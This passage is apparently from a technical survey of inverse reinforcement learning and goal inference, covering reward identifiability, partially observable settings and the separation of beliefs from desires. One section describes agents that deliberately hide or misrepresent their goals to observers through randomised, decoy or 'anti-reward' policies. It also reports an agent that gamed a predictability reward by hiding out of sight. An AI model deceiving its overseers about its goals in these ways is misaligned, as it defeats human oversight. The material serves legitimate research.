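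The same framework includes a version of the hypothesis that the robot's legibility score lacks. Lepers and colleagues add a candidate "goal" that stands for acting at random, and an agent planning what they call explicable behaviour tries to make that candidate look unlikely. In the maze, this agent goes straight to a visible cell that lies on the way to all three goals, so the observer can tell that it has a goal but not which one.

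Signalling can also keep an agent from doing its task. An agent rewarded only for taking predictable actions found a place out of sight and stayed there, because the observer kept correctly predicting "down". Adding the penalty for moving prevented this. All the observers here were simulated, and the agent knew exactly how they reasoned. A person watching someone step in and out of view might conclude that the other person was lost.

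### Hiding a goal

An observer learns nothing about an agent's goal from an action that is equally likely under every goal. This can happen even without randomness. In the three-by-two grid, an agent that always goes up first, whatever its goal, keeps that goal hidden until the second step.

Much of the early work on concealment tried to make an agent's behaviour more random. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) found that an observer needed more observations to predict an agent's path when the path had higher entropy. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings and must still earn a minimum reward. But an unpredictable path can still reveal the agent's goal. If a taxi driver takes a random route to the airport every morning, an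 observer can still learn that the airport is the destination. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2018) makes a similar point about transition probabilities, which an observer may still learn when paths are more random.

*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that the objection holds for goals. It considers an agent that sees the state and acts as randomly as it can while still getting a set minimum reward. The solution is again a softmax, with a higher temperature for a lower minimum. The log-ratio result therefore applies, and an observer who knows the policy's long-run behaviour can use standard maximum-entropy IRL to recover a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds for every minimum above the reward a completely random agent would get.

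Repeated actions can quickly reveal an agent's goal even when the agent acts randomly. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent must average at least 0.6. The most random policy that meets this requirement takes the better action 60 per cent of the time. Seeing one action gives an observer odds of only 1.5 to 1 that the agent prefers it. After 100 actions, with 60 of one and 40 of the other, the odds that the agent prefers the more frequent action are 1.5 to the power 20, or more than 3,000 to 1. Randomness therefore does little to protect a forest ranger whom poachers watch all season, though it can help if they watch for only one morning.

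An agent can hide its goal better by increasing the observer's uncertainty about that goal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, give the example of a driver in Paris with three possible destinations. At each step, their agent chooses among the actions that make progress towards its true goal, picking the one that would leave the observer's probabilities most evenly spread across the possible goals. Once a decoy destination has become implausible, the agent stops trying to make it seem likely. A second version mixes honest actions with deliberately irrational ones.

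They tested both versions on a simple goal-recognition program and on 69 people who knew that the agent might be deceiving them. Both the program and the people identified the true goal less reliably than they did with an honest agent. The irrational version hid the goal better but earned less reward. With either version, the goal became clearer as the agent took more actions, because the agent eventually had to reach it.

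An agent that hides its goal completely gives up some reward whenever the possible goals call for different actions. If two equally likely goals favour opposite actions by a margin of 1, an agent that behaves identically under both loses 0.5 per action on average. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats this as constrained planning, in which the agent maximises the entropy of a secret given everything the observer sees, subject to a minimum reward. The secret there is where the agent started or whether it ended in one of a set of secret states, but the same measure applies to a goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans both legible and illegible motion for scenes with several observers, using an observer model from earlier work on legibility.

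An agent can also give false evidence. Chirra and colleagues propose an alternative that adds an "anti-reward" to draw the agent away from its best paths, so that an observer mistakes the inferior ones for what it wants. In their benchmarks, this hid the reward function better than maximum randomness or noise added during training, even from two observers designed to allow for deception. Watching a consistently misleading agent for longer can also make an unsuspecting observer steadily more confident of the wrong goal, whereas watching a merely random one for longer brings the observer closer to the truth.

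## Recovering a reward function when the agent sees only part of the world

So far the observer has mostly chosen among a short list of goals. In inverse reinforcement learning there is usually no list, and the observer has to infer a reward for every action in every state. The Tiger problem has six such rewards, and a small robot-navigation problem has over a thousand. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows the agent's policy exactly.

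### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so zero reward fits anything a hard agent might do. A soft agent with nothing to gain would act as randomly as possible, so less random behaviour rules this answer out. But another ambiguity, potential-based shaping, affects hard and soft agents alike. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

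R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

At each step, the agent's reward increases by the Φ of its current state and decreases by the discounted Φ of the next one. Over a long sequence, all these terms cancel except the first. Every action value at s therefore rises by the same amount, Φ(s), so the policy does not change.

A cat is either in the garden or in the kitchen, and at each step it stays put or goes through a flap to the other side. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Under the kitchen reward, the cat earns 1 for every step it begins in the kitchen. Setting Φ to 0 for the garden and −10 for the kitchen turns this into a flap reward, under which the cat earns 9 for going from the garden to the kitchen, loses 9 for going from the kitchen to the garden, and gets nothing for staying put. Under either reward, the cat chooses the action that leads to the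 kitchen 71 per cent of the time, wherever it starts.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that shaping is the only ambiguity for a soft agent in a known world, provided that the observer also knows λ and γ. The log-ratio result from the previous section gives the differences between action values at each state. Only the soft value of each state is then missing, and once the observer picks a number v(s) for it, the rewards follow:

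R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities at each state add up to one, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n rewards free. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with an equivalent result from 2002.

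The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward equal to λ log π. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this log-policy reward as a stand-in for the true one. Shaping changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the stand-in preserves the difference in total reward between any two policies. This holds only if the world still works as it did when the observer was watching.

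### Watching the agent in a second environment

Suppose the flap jams, so that pushing it from the garden leaves the cat there. The three reward functions no longer make identical predictions.

| | Kitchen reward | Flap reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| Push the flap from the garden | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Push the flap from the kitchen | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |
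| Chance that a cat in the garden pushes a working flap | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chance that it pushes a jammed flap | 0.50 | Over 0.99 | 0.71 |

A cat that likes the kitchen has no reason to push a jammed flap, while one rewarded for pushing the flap would push it almost constantly. So an observer who watches the cat in both environments can tell which reward function is right.

Cao and colleagues proved in general that an observer who knows an agent's soft policies in two sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains "sufficiently different" in terms of shaping: no non-trivial potentials for the two environments may produce the same change in reward. A different discount factor can also be enough. In the cat example, observing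 a second cat with the same rewards but less patience would answer the question without a jammed flap.

The constant remains unknown. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. A cat that gets a reward of 1 in the kitchen behaves the same as a cat that gets a reward of −1 in the garden, if neither can leave the kitchen and garden.

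The theorem assumes the policies are known exactly, and it can be much less useful when they are estimated from data. Finding the rewards requires solving a set of linear equations, and Cao and colleagues warn that the solution is stable only if those equations are well conditioned. If the flap sticks one time in a hundred, the two environments technically satisfy the requirement, but the cat behaves almost the same way in both. Small errors in the estimated probabilities then become large errors in the reward.

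The theorem also assumes that each action in each state earns the same reward in both environments. The flap reward of 9 was calculated for a push that gets the cat into the kitchen. If the extra reward instead depended on where the cat ended up, a failed push would earn nothing. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The observer therefore can't detect the shaping by watching the agent in a second environment, but can predict what the agent will do without knowing about it.

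### Settling the question by assumption

Often there is no second environment, and the observer has to assume something about the reward instead. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, for example, the analyst takes the cost of replacing an engine as given. Kang proves that fixing one action's reward in each state determines every other reward, and describes it as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state.

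A normalisation that looks harmless can still lead to bad predictions. If the observer decides that staying put earns zero in both places, the only remaining explanation for the cat's behaviour is a reward for pushing the flap. The predictions are correct while the flap works. When it jams, the observer will expect the cat to push it for ever, even if the cat only likes being in the kitchen.

Assuming the reward depends only on the state works better here, because only the kitchen reward, with or without an added constant, satisfies that assumption. Kang's general requirement is that every non-constant Φ must produce a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. The assumption would be wrong for a cat that actually enjoyed pushing flaps.

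If rewards can change over time, the reward function has a free parameter for each state at every time step. Among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay choose the one that changes least often, and give an algorithm that finds it in polynomial time. This choice depends on a prior belief that people's goals are fairly steady, because here again the data don't support it over the others.

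### The same ambiguity in a POMDP

Shaping works in the same way on an agent that acts on beliefs. It raises every action value at belief b by the average of Φ over that belief, so the agent's policy doesn't change. The shaping term depends on T, the effects of actions, but not on O, the probabilities of observations. Changing how well the agent hears therefore can't resolve this ambiguity, though it can change the agent's behaviour a great deal. To resolve it, the observer would have to change the effects of actions or the agent's discount factor.

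Partial observability also makes the calculation much harder. An agent that sees the state has finitely many deterministic policies, and an observer can test a reward function by checking that none of them beats the agent's own. But an agent that sees only part of the world acts on its beliefs about the state, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs and infinitely many policies over them. Choi and Kim found ways to test a reward function using only a finite number of comparisons.

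### Comparing an expert's policy with its alternatives

In the simpler of Choi and Kim's two settings, the observer has the expert's whole policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node specifies an action and each possible observation determines the next node. Engineers may have such a controller for a spoken dialogue system, for example, without knowing what reward function would justify it. For the Tiger problem, the expert's controller has five nodes: one for opening each door, and three for listening, depending on whether the observations so far favour the left, the right or neither.

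If the observer knows the world model, the value of a controller at any belief is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Requiring the expert's controller to have at least as high a value as some alternative therefore gives a linear inequality in those rewards. Choi and Kim apply these inequalities only at beliefs that the expert can reach, and only to alternatives that depart from the expert's controller for one step and then return to it.

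A departure can start at any of |N| nodes. It consists of one of |A| actions and, for each of |Z| possible observations, one of |N| nodes to continue from. This gives |N| × |A| × |N|^|Z| alternatives, or 5 × 3 × 5² = 375 for the Tiger problem. The number grows exponentially with the number of possible observations.

Choi and Kim first reduce this number by using the fact that the value of a departure doesn't depend on the node it started from. The observer therefore needs only one copy of each, or 75 for the Tiger problem. The witness theorem, from Kaelbling and colleagues, reduces the number further. The contributions of different observations to a plan's value add up, so if changing the next node for several observations at once would improve the plan, changing it for at least one of them alone must also improve it. For actions that the expert already uses, the observer therefore needs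 to check only changes for one observation at a time, and there are at most |N|²|Z| of these changes. For actions that the expert never takes, the observer must still check the longer list.

| Problem | All one-step departures | One copy of each | With the witness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| Rock Sample | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |
| Heaven/Hell | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |

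In Rock Sample, a rover with a noisy sensor looks for valuable rocks on a four-by-four map. The witness theorem cut the computing time from 78 seconds to 4. In Heaven/Hell, an agent must visit a priest to learn which of two cells is heaven. Computation took 6 seconds with the theorem and was infeasible without it.

These inequalities still allow infinitely many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Choi and Kim choose the function that maximises the total margin by which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives, minus a penalty that favours functions with few non-zero rewards. When they scored policies by the true reward, the best policy for the learned reward did as well as the expert's on four of five test problems.

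Rock Sample was the exception, because there the ambiguity led to much worse behaviour. The expert's policy was optimal under the learned reward, as required, but so was a different policy that earned 13.42 less than the expert's 21.11 under the true reward.

Even a successful result can describe the expert's habits more than its goal. In Heaven/Hell, the true function rewards reaching heaven and penalises reaching hell. The learned function instead gives a reward of 1 for particular moves along the expert's route. It reproduces the expert's behaviour on that map, but would probably be a poor guide if the priest were somewhere else.

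A learned reward function that is numerically closer to the true one isn't necessarily better. Choi and Kim give two alternatives to the true rewards in the Tiger problem. Lowering the reward for opening the correct door from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Raising the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a slightly smaller change in Euclidean distance, but it reduces the value of the resulting policy from 1.93 to 1.02. The sensible test is therefore how well an agent pursuing the learned reward would do under the true rewards.

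### Learning from recorded tracks

More often, the observer has only records of the expert's actions and observations. Choi and Kim reconstruct the expert's belief at each step with Bayes' rule. They also assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "reached the exit" or "hit a wall", so the observer only has to find the weights.

Their procedure guesses the weights, solves the POMDP for the best policy, compares that policy with the expert's, and adjusts the weights to make the expert's policy score higher than every policy found so far. One version compares estimated values. Two others compare feature totals, meaning how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average, with later steps discounted. The table shows how well the resulting policies did under the true reward after learning from 2,000 tracks.

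| Problem and features | Expert | Comparing values | Comparing feature totals (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, one feature per state and action | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 and 1.93 |
| Heaven/Hell, one feature per state | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 and 8.64 |
| Rock Sample, about a dozen well-chosen features | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 and 20.38 |
| Rock Sample, 1,024 features | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 and 19.05 |

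Comparing feature totals was more reliable because very different weights can give almost the same value. If two policies have similar feature totals, they earn similar rewards whatever the true weights are. This helps someone who wants to imitate the expert, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that matching the totals does not identify the weights. The Rock Sample results also show how much it helps to have a short list of relevant features, which already gives the observer a good deal of information about what the expert might want.

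### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can match the expert's feature totals, and maximum-entropy IRL chooses the one with the highest entropy. The original version, by Ziebart and colleagues, measures the entropy of whole paths, which causes problems when actions have random results. A later version by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey uses causal entropy, the sum of each action's entropy given only what has happened so far, so the agent can't use information about future random results.

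The result is the soft policy again. Maximising entropy while matching the feature totals requires a multiplier for each feature, and these multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. The observer finds them by repeating one adjustment:

new weight = old weight + step size × (expert's feature total − soft policy's feature total)

If the expert reached the exit more often than the current soft policy does, the weight on exits goes up. The weights stop changing when the totals match. Matching the totals selects a policy, but it doesn't by itself remove the shaping ambiguity, because different weights will fit equally well if the features can express a shaping term.

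### When the expert sees more than the learner

In robotics, the observer is often a learner that must later do the task itself, perhaps with poorer sensors than the expert had. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, note that even a learner that knew the true reward might have to behave differently from an expert with better sensors. For example, an expert that can see a trap may walk close past it, but a learner that can't see it should keep well away. The learner may then have no policy that matches the expert's feature totals.

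Their remedy is to give the learner a rule about the task, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter a trap" or "stay off the gravel until you reach the goal". The learner looks for a policy that comes close to the expert's feature totals, has high causal entropy and obeys the rule with at least a set probability. The optimisation is difficult because the learner must act the same way in states it cannot tell apart. The algorithm solves a series of linear approximations, checks each new policy in the original problem, and takes smaller steps whenever a policy is no better. It may find only a locally optimal policy.

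Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, tested reward recovery in a maze where the learner could see only the walls next to it. They compared learning with and without a rule that the learner must avoid the maze's traps with probability at least 0.9. Without the rule, a learner with no memory collected 57 per cent less reward when it learned from an expert who saw everything than when it learned from one with the same limited view as itself. A small memory reduced the loss to 18 per cent. With the rule, there was almost no loss. In a harder game, where the agent had to reach an exit without being detected by two patrolling players, the learner failed without a rule and found an optimal policy with one.

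These figures measure how well the learner performed, not how accurately it inferred the expert's goal. The rule gave it part of that goal directly, because "avoid the traps" is close to one of the three features whose weights it was supposed to learn. In a simulation of a ground vehicle, the expert often drove over gravel, which the researchers' chosen reward function penalised heavily. The learner avoided gravel only because a rule against it overrode the demonstrations. A task rule is very useful for building a robot that does what its designers want, but an observer trying to find out what a stranger wants would not have one.

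The optimiser can handle much larger problems than Choi and Kim's, whose largest had 129 states. Given a reward function, it took less than an hour to find a policy for a pursuit game with 36,361 states, while the other solvers found none in that time. On small problems, an established belief-based solver did better. In the maze, it reached 47.83 in a quarter of a second, while the new method with memory reached 46.32 in two seconds.

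Other goals depend on history, so a reward based only on the current state can't express them. Someone who has to collect a parcel and then deliver it will behave differently at the same street corner before and after collecting it. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) represents such goals as reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached. Its algorithm uses the agent's action probabilities after each sequence of relevant events, up to a sufficient length. It recovers the machine exactly, except for differences that the behaviour can't reveal.

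### What the observer must already know

Methods that learn a reward function in a POMDP usually need a great deal of other information.

| Method | World model | What the observer has |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, from a controller | Known | The expert's complete policy |
| Choi and Kim, from tracks | Known | The expert's actions and observations |
| Djeumou and colleagues | Known | The expert's actions and observations, and possibly a task rule |

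An observer working from the expert's trajectories needs a record of what the expert saw, as well as the expert's initial belief. An observer who has the expert's complete controller doesn't need that record, because the controller specifies a response to every possible observation.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) relaxes some of these requirements for a restricted class of agents, those that gather evidence and decide when to stop, as in the Tiger problem with a single round. The observer doesn't need to know how reliable such an agent's observations are or to solve a POMDP.

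*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) replaces demonstrations with judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The observer first learns an approximate world model, then uses it to reconstruct the beliefs along each trajectory and fits a reward function to the judgements. Errors in the model distort those beliefs, and the paper bounds how much this can change the estimated reward. The observer still needs a record of the observations. Methods that reconstruct beliefs from demonstrations, like Choi and Kim's, also assume that the agent updated its beliefs using the same world model as the observer.

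## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

An observer who is wrong about an agent's beliefs will usually infer the wrong goal. Suppose a box may contain a prize, and opening it costs 1. A confident agent gives the prize a probability of 0.8 and values it at 5, while a keen agent gives it a probability of only 0.4 but values it at 10. Both expect the contents to be worth 4 on average, so both expect a net gain of 3 from opening the box. Varying the price wouldn't distinguish them, because both would open the box at any price below 4 and leave it closed at any price above that. Occasional mistakes don't distinguish them either, because the two agents have the same action values, so a soft policy gives them the same choice probabilities at any given temperature.

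### How to tell the two agents apart

The agents can now pay to look inside the box before deciding whether to open it. If V is the value of the prize and p is the agent's probability that it is there, opening the box without looking is worth pV − 1. An agent that looks first opens the box only if it is full, which is worth p(V − 1) before the cost of the look. The difference is 1 − p, or in general (1 − p) times the opening cost. V cancels, so the value of a look depends only on the agent's doubt. It is 0.2 for the confident agent and 0.6 for the keen one, so if a look costs 0.4, only the keen agent will pay for it.

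Soft agents are harder to tell apart. At λ = 0.2, the keen agent looks 73 per cent of the time and the confident one 27 per cent. Each look multiplies the odds in favour of "keen" by 2.7, and three looks in a row multiply them by 20.

The observer can also remove the agents' disagreement about whether the box is full. If the box has a glass lid and both agents can see the prize, the confident agent will pay up to 5 to open it and the keen agent up to 10, so at a price of 7 only the keen agent opens it. Alternatively, the observer can replace the prize with something it knows is worth 2 to either agent. As long as the swap doesn't change their beliefs about whether the box is full, the confident agent expects a net gain of 0.6 and opens it, while the keen agent expects to lose 0.2 and leaves it shut.

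All these tests rely on some payoff that the observer already knows. The look separates the agents only because both lose exactly 1 if they open an empty box. An easy-going agent might also give the prize a probability of 0.4, but gain 8 if the box is full and lose only 1/3 if it is empty. It expects to gain 3 from opening the box and values a look at 0.2, just like the confident agent. It gives a full box half the probability and twice the reward that the confident agent does, and an empty box three times the probability and a third of the loss. These changes cancel in every expected value, including the value of information, whenever the hidden fact stays fixed while the agent acts. An observer who knows nothing about how the payoffs depend on the hidden fact therefore can't separate beliefs from goals by watching the agent look.

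### What an observer has to assume

The box is a small example of a general shortage of data. If an agent sees the state and has ten possible states and two actions, its policy supplies only ten independent numbers for its 20 rewards, which is the shortage behind reward shaping. If its beliefs are unknown too, the observer also needs 180 transition probabilities, because each of the 20 combinations of state and action can lead to any of ten states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar count for the general case and concludes that behaviour alone only partly identifies an agent's preferences and beliefs. (The survey describes this as having "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round.)

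Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. The observer can then estimate the transition probabilities from what happens and attribute them to the agent, which leaves only the shaping problem. Rawat and Rust point out that "model-free" methods, which learn from recorded transitions without estimating any probabilities, implicitly make the same assumption. When the agent's beliefs are wrong, the observer mistakenly attributes their effects to the agent's reward. If the box is really full 80 per cent of the time, an observer who assumes correct beliefs will conclude that the keen agent values the prize at 5.

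Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can study the beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players, in work that Rawat and Rust describe. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Where a player serves is then evidence of how they think each direction affects their chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that the servers' suboptimal choices come from distorted beliefs.

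Even when the reward is known, the observer cannot infer the agent's beliefs without further restrictions. In the ten-state example, one task with a known reward gives ten numbers, but there are 180 probabilities to work out. The observer would need at least 18 tasks, even if each one added ten independent numbers. The tennis study needs only one task because it restricts the form that the servers' beliefs can take.

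An observer who knows neither the agent's rewards nor its beliefs can't infer them uniquely from its behaviour, but can still make some predictions safely. For example, to predict what happens if the price of opening the box goes up, the observer doesn't need to tell the confident agent from the keen one, because both stop opening it at 4. Rawat and Rust cite general results of this kind. They also say there is little work on whether people's suboptimal behaviour comes from wrong beliefs or from an inability to find the best action.

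### Judging a walker's desires and beliefs together

People seem to infer desires and beliefs together without much trouble. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), a smaller predecessor of the 2017 food-truck study, showed 16 people the same kind of animation. After each scene, viewers rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected, before setting off, to find in the parking spot behind the building. The analysis covered 54 scenes and excluded those that paused halfway, because many viewers had found them confusing.

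The computer model treats the student as a POMDP agent. Every action gives him a reward of −1, and eating at a truck gives him one of seven rewards between −20 and 100. The model computes a plan for every combination of truck rewards, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of rewards and initial beliefs best explain his walk.

Walking round the building plays the same role as paying to look inside the box. A long detour suggests that the student strongly expected a better truck on the other side. Going straight to a truck he can already see suggests only that he likes it more than the others. These comparisons are possible because each step reduces his payoff by a fixed, known amount.

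| Model of the student | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs and updates them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A student who never updates his beliefs has no reason to turn back after seeing the hidden truck, so under the third model such turns imply very implausible starting beliefs. This model matched people's ratings of desires slightly worse than the model with no uncertainty. Giving the agent beliefs therefore helps only if the observer also models what the agent sees along the way.

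The best model matched people's judgements about beliefs less well than their judgements about desires, and the same was true in the larger 2017 study. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because actions are more direct evidence of desires than of beliefs. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as plainly what they think is in it.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with 600 questions about videos of people searching for things at home. It avoids much of the ambiguity between goals and beliefs because its questions often state one and ask about the other. The 300 questions about beliefs mostly state what the person is looking for, and one type of question about goals states what the person believes. In an example of that type, Mark walks towards a cabinet that contains a water glass. The question states that he doesn't think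 the glass is there, so he is more likely to be looking for a cupcake. People answered the questions well, but GPT-4 and other models of the time made large, systematic errors.

### Inferring beliefs and costs from foraging

*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) describes a method for inferring an animal's beliefs and costs together. The method assumes the animal acts sensibly given its own idea of the task, which may be wrong. In the paper's task, food appears and disappears at random in two boxes, and a colour on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle.

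The method was tested on a simulated agent. Its rewards were 1 for food, −0.3 for pressing the button, −0.2 for each move, and 0.2 for resting in the middle. Some of the agent's beliefs were false. For example, it believed that food appeared in the first box with probability 0.2 per step and disappeared with probability 0.1, but the true probabilities were 0.15 and 0.05.

The observer saw 5,000 steps of the agent's actions and everything the agent sensed. It also knew the structure of the task and that food was worth 1, but it had to estimate the costs and the rates the agent assumed. The algorithm starts by guessing these numbers and uses them to infer what the agent probably believed about each box at each moment. Then it adjusts the numbers to make the agent's actions more likely given those beliefs. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, though other numbers might fit better.

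The estimates were close to the true values, and the remaining errors partly cancelled out. The estimated agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real agent did, which would have made it press the button more, but it was also more averse to pressing. The confident agent and the keen agent differ in a similar way, since the confident agent has more hopeful beliefs but less favourable rewards.

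As a check, Wu and colleagues simulated a second agent using the estimated values. It pressed, walked and rested about as often as the original and with similar timing. This is good evidence that the estimates predict behaviour in the same task, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because the two agents behaved almost identically despite having somewhat different beliefs and costs.

Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink the errors. That is plausible here, although no amount of data would help with a single box that the agent can only open or leave. After the forager empties a box, it knows that no food is left, and its estimate of the chance of food then rises at the rate it assumes food returns. Its costs don't depend on how long it has been away. Its responses to different delays and colours should therefore help to separate its beliefs from its costs.

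*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) extends the approach to continuous movement. In the main task, an agent in virtual reality has to stop where a "firefly" briefly flashed, while judging its own motion from noisy visual cues. Solving this task again for every guess at the agent's beliefs would take too long, so Daptardar and colleagues train a neural network on many possible agents to give a near-optimal policy for any of them. The observer then adjusts the guess until the policy fits the behaviour.

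This recovered the beliefs and costs of simulated agents to within the error expected from limited data. Daptardar and colleagues say that inferring rewards and dynamics together is "in general, an ill-posed problem", but that it becomes solvable when the model is constrained enough. The models of foraging and firefly-catching are constrained enough because the agent is assumed to know the rules and to be wrong only about a few numbers. Describing an animal that misunderstood the rules would require a larger model and more data to fit it.

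### Learning an agent's mistaken physics

Inferring an agent's goals is easier if the observer first learns the agent's beliefs from tasks where the goal is known. Reddy and colleagues do this for people who misjudge how their actions affect the world. For each practice task, the observer knows the reward and computes a soft policy from a guess about what the person believes each action will do. It then adjusts the guess to make the person's actions as likely as possible under that policy. The observer ignores what happened after each action, since the person may have expected something else.

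With only one practice task, the observer could explain almost any behaviour by assuming that the person expected every action they took to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. In some experiments they also assume that people confuse one control with another, so some available action could actually produce each result a person expects.

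In a simulated grid world, standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover the rewards of agents with false beliefs about their controls. It recovered them accurately when it used the beliefs learned from the practice tasks. A method that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

They then tested the method with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine tasks with known goals. Players crashed often, and the method showed that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. To help them, the program used this finding to predict where a player expected the craft to go after pressing a control, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that place under the real physics.

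With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their average agreement that their actions were carried out, a statement that did not mention intention, rose from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that was not statistically significant.

These results show that the help worked, but they are weaker evidence about what the players believed. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make the game easier for anyone and would suit players who understood the physics but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the true dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Because the study compared the help only with no help, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from modelling the players'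 beliefs and how much from slowing the craft down.

### Learning about the world from someone who knows it

An observer can learn about the world from an expert agent's beliefs. Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, tested this on the Tiger problem. The expert knew how the game worked and followed a soft policy. The learner did not know how often the tiger was on the left, how reliable the growls from the left and from the right were, or how bad it was to meet the tiger. It started with rough prior estimates of these four values and watched 100 steps of play, about 22 rounds.

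A conventional learner uses only the growls, while Makino and Takeuchi's learner also uses the expert's choices. For each guess at the four unknowns, their learner solves the POMDP and calculates how likely the expert's actions would be if that guess were right. The table gives typical errors over 100 demonstrations. Each cell has two figures because the researchers tried two algorithms for each kind of learner.

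| Unknown (true value) | Error using growls only | Error using growls and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is on the left (0.6) | 0.143 and 0.091 | 0.057 and 0.059 |
| Reliability of hearing, tiger on the left (0.85) | 0.189 and 0.145 | 0.047 and 0.048 |
| Reliability of hearing, tiger on the right (0.85) | 0.241 and 0.170 | 0.057 and 0.061 |
| Reward for opening the tiger's door (−100) | Cannot be estimated | 19.4 and 22.3 |

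The expert's choices are so informative because the expert opens a door soon after the growls begin to agree, which would be reckless if its hearing were poor. When the learners then played the game, those that had used the expert's choices averaged 1.04 and 1.09 per step, close to the expert's 1.15. Those that had used only the growls lost an average of 8.58 and 0.13 per step, because a few had learned disastrous policies.

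The learner could estimate how well the expert heard and how much it feared the tiger together because it assumed that the expert knew how accurate its own hearing was. The learner therefore used a single number for hearing accuracy to explain both how often the growls agreed and how soon the expert acted on them. If the expert had overrated its hearing, the learner would have mistaken the expert's quick decisions for indifference to tigers.

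Makino and Takeuchi also tried a ticket-selling dialogue with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown numbers describing the customers' preferred routes, their ways of talking and the errors in speech recognition. The learner again did significantly better when it used the expert's choices than when it used only the customers' replies, but it didn't reach the expert's level. The researchers suspect their planner was too approximate, since they had to limit it to 40 seconds for each guess.

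People also learn about the world by watching others, and they have to decide when this is worth the time. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision with a game in which the player has to reach a treasure chest that may be behind a coloured barrier. Only one of several wizards has the matching amulet that opens the barrier. The player can explore or spend a turn watching another character, who usually knows which wizard to visit but may be after a different chest.

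How much the player can learn from watching another character depends on that character's goal. If the character needs the amulet and walks past a wizard, that wizard probably doesn't have it. A character heading for a chest with no barrier would walk past every wizard, so the player would learn nothing about them from its route. Ying and colleagues' model therefore infers the character's goal and belief together, simulates what it would do next under each possibility, and watches only if the expected reduction in exploration justifies the turns spent watching.

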